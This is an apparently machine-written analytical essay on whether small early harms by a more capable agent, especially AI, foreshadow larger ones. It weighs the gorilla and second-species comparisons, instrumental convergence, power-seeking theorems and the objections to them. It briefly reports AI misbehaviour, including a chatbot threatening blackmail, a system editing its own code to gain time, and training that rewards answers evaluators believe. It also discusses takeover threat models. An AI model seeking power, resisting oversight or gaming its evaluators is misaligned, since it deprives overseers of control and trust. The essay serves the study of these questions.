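# Do Small Early Harms from a More Capable Agent Foreshadow Larger Ones? The Comparison with Human Impact on Other Species

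## The argument and where the gorilla comparison comes from

According to the early-harm argument, a small harm that a newcomer does early on is evidence that it will do much larger harm later. A newcomer here is an agent or species that arrives among others less capable than itself. People who make this argument usually point to what humans have done to gorillas and other animals. They usually have artificial intelligence in mind, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at almost every cognitive task.

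No single published text lays out the whole argument. Its parts sit in books, talks and web pages, most of which argue for something slightly different. Put together, they come to this:

1. A newcomer has done a small harm to those already there.
2. The harm came from what the newcomer wants together with what it can do.
3. What it can do will grow.
4. What it wants will not change in favour of those already there.
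5. So it will probably do much larger harm later.

The argument treats an early harm as a clue to the wants and abilities behind it, so it doesn't depend on the harm's size. A ship's crew might land on an island and kill three flightless birds, which barely affects the population. But the crew liked the taste, found the birds easy to catch, and plans to come back with families and dogs. Another crew might kill three birds for a museum and sail away for good. Both crews do the same harm, but only the first gives a reason to expect more deaths. Someone may also care about the three birds for their own sake, but the argument doesn't require that.

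Here, saying that a machine "wants" an outcome means that its behaviour tends towards that outcome, with no claim about inner experience. Harmful wants don't have to be hostile. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) gives the example of pigs, which are kept in cramped cages because people like bacon, though nobody involved is trying to enslave the species. The paper warns of this kind of indifference, which it expects to grow as the gap in intelligence widens.

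In AI, bad wants are usually called misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, raises nearly the same question about early harms from misalignment. It gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail and hacking, though nobody had intended it to. The report says it is "unclear whether such instances foreshadow more harmful behaviours" that could contribute to a loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

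According to the same review, such an outcome would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opening. The numbered premises cover capabilities ("can do") and propensity ("wants"), but not the environment. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. These conditions matter a good deal for AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools such as a browser or a terminal), and people decide most of them. So the argument assumes, without saying so, that nobody takes away the newcomer's opportunities or alters the newcomer itself between the small harm and the large one.

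Some published texts come close to stating premises 1 and 2 for AI. An essay in TIME says that present AI harms and the risk of extinction have "common root causes", and infers that people working on either have much to gain from cooperating. *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), lists incidents that it treats as warning signs. In one, a system built by the company Sakana tried to modify its own code to give itself more time for its assignment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the incidents were small, that the systems were weak, and that nobody knows whether the systems were thinking deceptively or only playing a rogue AI. The small incidents and weak systems do not count against the early-harm argument. The uncertainty about deception is more awkward for it, because an incident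 that was only play-acting may reveal little about what a later system will pursue.

### From Turing's lecture to the second species argument

The worry about losing control to machines predates the gorilla comparison. In a 1951 lecture quoted in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design even better ones. Vernor Vinge took up Good's idea in his essay *Technological Singularity* and added a comparison with other species, writing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits,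 robins or chimpanzees.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison famous in *Superintelligence* (2014). His first chapter begins with human ancestors swinging through the African canopy a few million years ago. Some "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" then produced a great leap in cognitive ability, and with it language, technology and cumulative culture. The effect on growth was slow to appear. Bostrom estimates that in early prehistory, human productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support one million more people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and it now takes ninety minutes, so an observer who judged humans by their early growth would have greatly underestimated their later growth.

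Bostrom concludes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a superintelligence. The Oxford Martin School's announcement of his book (2014) repeated the one advantage he sees for humans, which is that they get to make the first move. In 2015 Bostrom used chimpanzees instead, asking why they had never flicked humanity's off switch. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, quotes his answer that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

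Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also contains a fable about sparrows, which the physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2014) retells. The sparrows are tired of building nests and hunting for food, so they decide to find an owl to look after them and guard them against the neighbour's cat. A minority objects that no sparrow knows how to domesticate an owl, though they could hardly learn without having one. The story ends when a party flies off to look for an owl's egg, so the sparrows have no early harm to go on. The early-harm argument would apply later, if the owl hatched and slightly hurt a sparrow, and the flock had to decide whether worse harm would follow.

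Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the comparison its name. In an April 2017 talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017), he called the problem of creating something more intelligent than one's own species "the gorilla problem". His 2019 book *Human Compatible* defines it as the problem of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. In the passage that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces, Russell writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally created the human lineage around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future "beyond that which we deign to allow". An article he adapted from the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, extends the comparison to chimpanzees and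 all the species that humans have already wiped out.

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the researcher Richard Ngo gave the same idea a more careful form and a second name, the second species argument. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks.) He argued that humans control the world through abilities that AI systems will eventually have to a greater degree, so if those systems don't want to obey, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. His version has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; the goals will be misaligned, meaning they conflict with human ones; and such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. In his conclusion, he ranked his confidence in each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold.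 He was most confident that superintelligent machines would be built, then that misaligned ones would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would pursue large-scale goals at all. The early-harm argument depends most on claims about what the more capable agent wants, and Ngo was least confident about those claims.

AI Impacts has boiled the second species argument down to three steps on its wiki:

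1. Humans dominate other animals, to the point of driving some extinct, mainly because of superior cognitive abilities. When humans and animals conflict over the use of land, human desires tend to prevail.
2. Therefore, if another "species" turns up that is cognitively superior to humans, control over the future will pass out of human hands, and most of the future's value will go with it.
3. AI will take over from humans as the cognitively strongest "species".

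The wiki's second step combines two outcomes, losing control and losing most of what is valuable. The group's summary of the same year, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, omits the loss of value and concludes only that AI will dominate humans. It also attributes human dominance to coordination as well as cognition. Both versions infer a general rule from one species' rise. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), though sympathetic, calls this kind of reasoning "suggestive, but far from airtight".

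### Control is one claim and early harm is another

The control claim is that a more capable species ends up in charge of less capable ones. It is easy to confuse with the early-harm claim, which says that the more capable species' first small harms foreshadow larger ones. In the passages above, Bostrom, Russell and Ngo use humans and other animals to support the control claim. None of those passages describes the first injury a human ancestor did to a gorilla, or asks whether a clever gorilla could have predicted later harms from it. In his 2017 talk, Russell jokes that the gorillas hold a meeting on whether making humans was a good idea, but the meeting takes place now, millions of years late, when the answer is obvious.

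Either claim can be true without the other. A newcomer might take control without having done any earlier harm, either because it was too weak to hurt anyone until it was strong enough to win or because it had reason to behave until then. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the control claim in about its strongest form, yet they deny that harm must rise in proportion to capability. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the same website, they write that nobody should expect an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence to destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to hominids didn't get a tenth of the way to the moon. If they are right, a small harm may still be a warning, but it can't be used to predict the size of later harms, and an absence of harm is little comfort. Conversely, a newcomer's first harms might reveal exactly what it wants, and the others might then stop it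 well before it takes control.

The gorilla comparison supports the early-harm claim only if we add a premise about causes, that the early and later harms come from the same wants. Suppose the first people to harm gorillas wanted meat and later people wanted land. A gorilla that fully understood the conflict over meat would still not have foreseen the one over land, unless it drew the broader lesson that humans take what they want when gorillas are in the way. Much of the dispute is about how broad a lesson one small harm can support.

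The argument also requires that the first harm was small because the newcomer couldn't do more, and that the wants behind it last. Toddlers hit and bite with all the strength they have, but most of them stop, even though they grow many times stronger. A forecast that assumed biting would get worse in proportion to strength would predict adults far more violent than they are. It would fail because of premise 4, that the wants last. The gorilla comparison can't support premise 4 for AI, because it concerns what humans kept wanting.

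Finally, the argument requires that dangerous newcomers do small early harms more often than harmless ones do. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If newcomers that turn out harmless are just as likely to do small harms at the start, the ratio is 1 and those harms don't help predict which newcomers are dangerous. One species' history isn't enough to estimate the ratio, especially when people chose that history because they knew how it ended. An estimate needs a reference class, a set of past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and the set has to include newcomers that did a little harm and then no more.

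People disagree about whether these gaps can be filled. Some hold that early harms reveal a lasting conflict, since agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own continuation (known as instrumental convergence). Others answer that the goals differ, because humans inherited theirs from evolution and an AI system need not have anything like them. Still others argue that the capabilities differ, because something besides individual intelligence put humans in charge, so a more intelligent machine would not automatically follow the same path.

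On the remaining view, people correct the harms. In the talk that introduced the gorilla problem, Russell gave the example of a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat for the children's dinner. He said that one such incident would end the domestic robot industry. The incident would be a warning shot, a harm small enough to survive and clear enough to make people act to prevent a larger one.

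These views differ on three questions of fact: how often great harm followed when humans first did a little harm to other species; how much one small harm, or the lack of one, should change an estimate of later harm; and whether the harms AI systems cause have grown as the systems have become more capable.

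## The case that early harms reveal a lasting conflict of interest

The best case for the early-harm argument doesn't assume that the more capable agent has any ill will. Most people who have harmed animals had nothing against them. A farmer who drains a marsh wants a dry field, and the frogs die because they need the water. With a spade, he can drain a corner of the marsh in a winter. If he gets a diesel pump, he can drain the whole valley, but he still wants dry land and has no new reason to care about the frogs if they didn't matter to him before.

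Writers on AI risk usually have in mind harm that comes from indifference. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Amnon Eden reports that nearly all informed accounts of superintelligence reject the film plot in which robots turn hostile. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, "The issue is not malice, but indifference".

An early harm is stronger evidence of later harm when it comes from indifference rather than anger. An angry agent may stop when the quarrel is over, but an indifferent one harms others whenever doing so comes with getting something it wants, and this happens more often as it becomes more capable.

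A small harm can also show roughly how little the newcomer cares. Suppose a builder knows that a tree holds a nest and fells it anyway to save ten minutes. He values the nest at less than ten minutes of his time, so we can expect him to fell other trees with nests whenever sparing one would take at least that long. If he hadn't noticed the nest, we couldn't tell from the felling what he would have given up to save it. The prediction also assumes that he won't value nests more as they become rare.

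### A model with land

Suppose the natives live on all of a territory, and a newcomer takes half of the land it can use. When its tools let it use 2% of the land, the natives lose 1%. When better tools let it use 80%, the natives lose 40%. Their loss has grown fortyfold, although the newcomer's goals haven't changed.

Now suppose the newcomer's demand stops at 1% of the territory. The natives lose 1% at first and never more, however good the newcomer's tools become. If the newcomer can use a share *p* of the land and wants at most a share *d*, the natives lose the smaller of *p*/2 and *d*.

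| Land the newcomer can use | Loss if demand has no limit | Loss if demand stops at 10% | Loss if demand stops at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 80% | 40% | 10% | 1% |

Natives who have lost 1% of their land can't tell which of the three newcomers they face. Their past losses wouldn't help, because all three would have taken 0.5% when they could use 1%. The natives would have to wait until the newcomer could use 4% and then check whether their loss had doubled. Even then, they couldn't tell a newcomer with no limit from one that stops at 10%.

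This shows that the early-harm argument's fourth premise, that the newcomer's wants last, is not enough. A newcomer that stops at 1% also has lasting wants, yet it does no further harm. The argument therefore requires open-ended demand as well as growing power. Open-ended here means having no limit near what the newcomer has already taken.

Greater skill can even reduce the harm. A newcomer that wants a fixed amount of grain needs only half as much land if it learns to double its yield. Human demand for land didn't stay fixed, but the reason is hard to see in any one person. A family can eat only so much, but the number of families grew and people found new things to want.

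The model leaves out natives who fight back. It also makes the loss rise smoothly, whereas some harms occur suddenly when a capability passes a threshold.

### Why demand might have no limit

Knowing what humans kept wanting isn't enough to tell us what a very different newcomer would want. Defenders of the argument therefore usually appeal to instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare agents with different goals to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom need to stop for fuel.

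Omohundro (2008) made an early version of this case in *The Basic AI Drives*, responding to the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. He argued that a goal-seeking system would tend to model its own operation and improve itself. A self-improving system would come to represent its goals as a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome with a number. He also expected such systems to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present unless designers "explicitly counteracted" them.

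Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about paperclips. But whatever it cared about, Bostrom expected it to have reason to seek five things: its own survival, the preservation of its present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. His example is a machine that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

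1. The machine wants as many digits as possible. Pi has infinitely many, so the machine never finishes.
2. More computers would produce more digits, and computers need metal, energy and land.
3. The machine therefore has a reason to acquire more of all three, and no amount is enough.
4. People use the same metal, energy and land. They might also switch the machine off.
5. The machine therefore has a reason to take what people use and to stop them from interfering.

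Nothing in these steps requires the machine to dislike anyone. In the land model, it is the newcomer with no limit.

A goal with an end point seems safer, because a machine whose only goal was to calculate the first thousand digits could do so and stop. Defenders can reply that it could never be completely sure the digits were right, and could always use another computer to check them. The force of this reply depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that reasoning like Bostrom's needs an account of this. If anything that raises the probability of success counts, then going from 99.99% sure to 99.999% sure promotes the machine's goal, but it doesn't follow that the machine would destroy a town for that small gain.

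If instrumental convergence holds, the natives can draw a broader lesson from a small harm. A gorilla that has seen humans kill for meat could infer that they will also want land and timber, which are useful for almost any human goal. But if the thesis means that nearly every capable newcomer has open-ended demand, the natives should have been afraid before anyone got hurt, and they learn little from the first injury.

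### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Bostrom reasons that many intelligent agents will probably pursue resources, because resources would help with so many goals. J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He says that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he's not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by hoarding resources first.

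Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about its desires. He assigns each way the world might turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same expected value, and each is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that value. Sia picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by each outcome's probability given that act.

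Random desires are equally likely to favour either of two acts. So if Sia can only seize the natives' land or leave it alone, the chance of seizure is 50%, which is a serious risk to the natives. But that figure depends on there being only two options. Gallow shows that with *n* options, the probability that Sia chooses any particular one is at least 1/2^(*n*−1) in realistic decisions, where Sia may care about the act itself as well as its results. This minimum is 12.5% for four options and about two in a million for twenty.

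He does find that some kinds of act are more likely than others:

- Sia leans towards acts with predictable results, at least if its desires follow a normal distribution. An act that could lead to many outcomes gets an average of many random numbers, which tends to be middling. An act with one certain outcome keeps that outcome's number, which is more often extreme, and so more often the best on offer.
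- Sia often leans towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can keep them and choose later between *a* and *b*, or change them and end up with *a*. It will keep them if the better of two outcomes beats a third. That happens two times in three if all three numbers come from the same distribution.
- Sia leans towards acts that lead to more choices. Suppose there is a different prize each day for ten days and Sia must take exactly one. The first day's prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits nine times in ten.

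Defenders can use these results to argue that Sia might have a reason to get rid of people, since people might change its desires or cut off its options. Gallow doubts that this follows. He says other thinking agents tend to force more decisions, so a world without people might offer Sia fewer choices. A bias towards more choices also isn't the same as a bias towards survival. It would favour a round of Russian roulette over a safe option if the safe option ended the game and surviving the round led to another choice. He adds that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. If you ask him for a number up to a billion, he's more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't pick either. He concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

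The bias towards keeping desires matters because the early-harm argument assumes that the newcomer's desires will last. Even this part of instrumental convergence is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and their co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

A defender can challenge Gallow's setup. His random numbers are independent, so from Sia's love of a world with a million digits of pi, we can't infer how it feels about a world with a million and one. Actual goals rarely differ this much between such similar worlds. An agent that wants digits wants them in nearly every world, and extra computers help in most of them. Gallow also allows Sia to care about how it reaches an outcome, so it might prefer not to stop calculating to repurpose people's atoms. Many earlier formal studies left out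 preferences of this kind. Whether to include them depends on what actual agents are like, and Gallow himself says that this question needs more careful empirical work.

Gallow's results also assume that we know nothing about Sia's desires, whereas natives who have lost 1% of their land know that the newcomer wanted that land enough to take it. They don't know how much more it wants, and he has weakened one of the main reasons for thinking that it will always want more.

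### How much power, and the theorems about it

The philosopher David Thorstad is more concerned with how far an agent would go. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that are often made together. The first, "Goal Realization", is that certain means would help with a wide range of goals. The second, "Goal Pursuit", is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those means. The third, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", is that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

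Thorstad hopes to be paid every month and has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the land model, values like these would limit demand. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue similarly in *Philosophy of AI* that a state can seek power without obliterating its rivals, since it may care at least somewhat about the people who live in them.

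The early-harm argument can rely on a weaker premise than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A newcomer that takes 40% of the land and then stops has done far more harm than it had at 1%, even if the natives still govern the rest. But the argument does require the newcomer's demand for land to be well above 1%, and Goal Pursuit doesn't specify how large that demand is.

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal reasoning with proofs. Thorstad concentrates on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is roughly how well the agent could do from there on, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

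Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, with later rewards discounted. *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

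Turner and colleagues then compare states across the different ways of reshuffling the rewards among them. They prove that a state with more options has more power than a state with fewer in at least as many reshufflings as it has less. Actions that keep options open tend to be optimal in the same sense. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and the two states in six ways, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, a sufficiently patient agent avoids shutdown.

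They also conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The early-harm argument depends on something like that conjecture, which the theorems don't prove. Thorstad points out that the theorems don't specify what the agent is trying to do, so an agent that keeps its options open might be doing so to save the whales.

His next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. The network has more options than the room, so the theorem now implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go there, the designers have an easy fix. But a sophisticated agent might see that counting sheep forever is much like being off, in which case the number of states is not a good guide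 to its behaviour.

Thorstad also doubts that reshuffling shows what an agent could easily have wanted. In his example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of reshufflings that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him much more likely to commit one.

This last objection works best for an agent whose upbringing or training steered it towards decent values, and nobody trained the first people to reach an island to care about its birds. Whether training does enough for AI systems is a separate dispute. Thorstad also concludes only that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A danger can be worth taking seriously without proof, and open-ended demand could be fairly common among capable agents even if no theorem shows that most of them have it.

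### Carlsmith's version

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI bases its worry about powerful agents on what he calls a backdrop picture, rather than on a theorem. In this picture, intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for transforming the world, and building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". As evidence of agency's power, he cites Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and a giant open-pit mine.

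Carlsmith gives several reasons why the comparison with other species is only suggestive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice. Human control over other species is also limited. His main reason is that chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI.

Carlsmith returned to the comparison in 2024, in the opening essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He reduces the second species argument to one premise and a conclusion. The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this an intuition pump, a story that prompts a judgement without proving it, and repeats that it's far from airtight. He adds that people often compare AI to aliens on their way to Earth, except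 that humans build AI.

Much of Carlsmith's essay is about what a story of conflict leaves out. He describes the filmmaker Craig Foster, who dived every day in a South African kelp forest until a wary octopus came to ride on his hand. He also describes Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and often said he loved them. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate Treadwell and his girlfriend. Werner Herzog, who made a film about Treadwell, saw only indifference in the bears' faces. Carlsmith finds indifference too simple a picture of AI systems, some of which he expects to be funny, gracious and extremely good at understanding people. But an AI system can understand people very well and still give their interests no weight.

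Carlsmith's report turns the intuition into an argument with six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. First, by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve. Second, people will have strong incentives to build them. Third, it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some of those deployed will seek power on a large scale, together causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Sixth, this would be an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability that all six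 are true at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

This version doesn't require most capable agents to have open-ended demand. If people deploy many systems, a few that seek power could be enough, so Gallow's distinction between "more likely" and "likely" weakens it less. Carlsmith also gives a reason why harm might keep growing after people notice it. A power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't act to prevent cleanup.

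He is less worried about systems that don't seek power. They may do a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they won't try to keep that power when people step in. So two early harms of the same size can be very different evidence about later harm. Suppose two newcomers each take 1% of the natives' land. When the natives complain, one gives the land back and the other builds a wall around it. The natives have much more reason to worry about the second newcomer, although the first may only be waiting for better tools.

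## The objection that AI systems need not have the goals of an evolved species

AI systems might have very different goals from those of a species that evolved without anyone's guidance, because companies shape every system they build. They choose the text it learns from, most of which people wrote, and reward it for some answers and not for others. They test it and decide whether to release it, and it then operates in offices that people run. Gorillas had no similar way to shape human goals, since they couldn't choose which early humans had children, or test a few and keep only the gentle ones.

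If that's right, it weakens two premises of the early-harm argument. An early harm need not reflect the system's goals (premise 2), because it might come from a mistake in the developers' work that they can find and fix. If it does reflect those goals, developers might be able to change them before the system becomes more capable (premise 4).

### When a comparison passes for a model

Without evidence that AI is more like one animal than another, comparing AI training to raising a particular animal only expresses how worried the speaker already was. For example, someone might compare it to raising a baby chimpanzee, which is sweet when it's small but may maul its owner when it's grown. This gives a vivid picture of an AI turning on its maker but doesn't explain how training works. People also raise golden retrievers, and that comparison suggests the opposite forecast.

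Critics of these comparisons accept some uses of them. The chimpanzee, for example, is a good way to explain that pleasant behaviour early on may not last. Showing that such a change is likely is much harder, because it requires treating the chimpanzee as one case in a reference class and collecting the other cases too, including retrievers, whose pleasant behaviour usually does last.

Defenders answer that nobody can think about a machine that doesn't exist yet without comparing it to something. Some critics predict that AI systems will grow up among people, speak their languages and become their helpers and friends. This prediction contains an implicit comparison, since much of its comfort comes from its resemblance to a description of children. When a comparison is explicit, listeners can at least see what to dispute. Defenders also like comparisons with aliens because nobody knows what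 aliens would do, although the word makes many people think of an invasion fleet.

A chimpanzee is dangerous because it inherits tendencies that a kind upbringing doesn't remove. Both sides can make progress by asking whether AI systems have anything similar, which depends on where their tendencies come from.

### Dogs and the control of breeding

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), answers the gorilla problem by pointing out that gorillas and humans are both products of natural selection, which he describes as a brutally competitive process that tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Dogs also have wild ancestors, but people have long decided which dogs breed, and they usually don't breed dogs that attack people. Biologists call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Boudry says AI is domesticated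 by this standard. People developed GPT-5 as the successor to GPT-4, which did not have to outcompete rival models in the wild and reproduce.

An early harm by a domesticated animal need not foreshadow larger ones, because breeders can select against the behaviour. If a puppy bites a child and the breeder never breeds from it, later litters should bite less. Boudry sees AI companies doing much the same when they rush to stamp out a chatbot's behaviour after it encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife. He also thinks AI has an advantage over dogs, because breeders had to start with wolves and never quite bred out their traits, whereas an AI system need not have a survival instinct in the first place.

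Boudry was responding to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that AI systems already undergo natural selection. They vary, later models inherit traits from earlier ones, and the most successful survive. Hendrycks expects competing companies and governments to adopt the most effective AI agents, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But they think selfishness comes from blind selection, and in AI people do the selecting. Boudry adds that fierce competition between airlines made flying safer because passengers value safety.

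Harm from an AI system can be harder to notice than a plane crash, though. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may never find out that it told them what they wanted to hear. Customers also put less pressure on a company when its product hurts somebody else. Boudry says that no country wants a weapon that turns on its makers, but a weapon that is safe for its makers can still harm other people.

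In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control the reproduction of AI systems, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to a summary by the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, they are alarmed because an evolving AI could pass on what it had learned and redesign itself, without waiting for lucky mutations. They want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

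Boudry agrees with most of this. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He would also ban the release of AI agents that copy themselves. Both sides therefore think AI could become more like an evolved species if people lost control of its reproduction. If they're right, an AI that copied itself to another server without permission would be a worse sign than one that insulted a user, even if the copy did no damage.

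### What training can miss

Developers can control which AI systems survive without controlling what goals those systems have. Suppose a company wants an honest system and rewards answers that its evaluators judge to be true. One system tends to give true answers, while another tends to give answers that evaluators will believe. Whenever the evaluators can check the facts, both systems give the same answers and get the same rewards, so nothing in the training favours the honest one. Their answers differ only on questions that the evaluators can't check, and those become more common as the systems become more capable than their evaluators.

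Müller and his co-authors make the related point that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. Boudry replies that dog breeders always worked this way, since they knew nothing about genes. But a dog doesn't know what its breeder is looking for, while an AI system that can work out what its testers want could use that knowledge to pass the test.

An early harm from an AI system is in one respect more informative than an early harm from humans, because developers try to make AI systems honest. Nobody tried to make the first human hunters kind to birds, so when they killed a bird, it showed only that they were ordinary hunters. If an AI system misleads a user despite its developers' efforts, it has either made an honest mistake or learned something in training that they didn't intend. If the developers can rule out a mistake, they know that their methods can fail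 without their noticing, and they may have used the same methods on the next system.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. The two seem linked because intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise within their groups. But intelligence helps a creature reach its goals without supplying them. Animals got their survival instinct from evolution, and AI systems did not evolve, so the paper concludes that their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

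The Scientific American article cites female Asian elephants and female orangutans as intelligent animals that don't seek dominance. The female elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Steven Pinker similarly complains, in a passage quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, LeCun later added that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss.

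All this may be true, but people can harm other species without trying to dominate them. The drive that LeCun describes mostly concerns an animal's place among its own kind, and humans have done much of their damage to other species because they wanted meat, timber and fields. When people clear a forest in Borneo to plant oil palms, for example, the orangutans lose their home even though nobody is trying to dominate them.

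The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick, in *Domination*, makes the same reply about AI. He expects an AI that dominates people to feel nothing about them, just as a tornado feels nothing about the houses in its path. It could dominate people without intending to. This is also why the argument from instrumental convergence does not depend on AI wanting power for its own sake.

LeCun's argument removes one reason to expect open-ended demand. People who compete for status want more than their neighbours have, and if the neighbours feel the same way, nobody ever has enough. An AI system that didn't care about status would lack this reason to keep taking more, though it might have others. But the argument also depends on people being able to give AI systems the goals they intend, and the two systems that give the same answers in training show how that could go wrong.

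### Three ways to end a species

In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the climate or habitat. They argue that none of these applies to current AI.

Those who raise this objection point out that people supply AI systems with resources, including energy, raw materials, chips and networks. An AI system can't mine copper or repair a power station. Even AI agents that can write software and run long tasks on computers depend on human crews for nearly all physical work. AI can still deprive people of resources, since a data centre uses land and electricity that a town could have used. In the land model from the previous section, the natives' loss is the same whether the newcomer seizes a field or somebody else signs it over. But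 if a company signs it over, the loss is better evidence of what the company wants than of what the AI does.

Richards and colleagues say that AI can't physically hunt people, though it could kill very many if someone gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. They would be alarmed by any government building such weapons, with or without superintelligence. Butterick thinks a milder version has already arrived. He cites reporting on AI in warfare and sees no difference in agency between a robot that fires a rifle and a system that picks targets for a human to shoot. But an army gives that system its task, so the deaths it causes are weak evidence of what an AI would do of its own accord.

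The third cause is the hardest to dismiss. Richards and colleagues reply that AI produced a minuscule share even of the computing sector's emissions, but this describes 2023, before companies began building data centres on a much larger scale. They also reply that data centres don't get built without people, which still holds because people decide how many to build.

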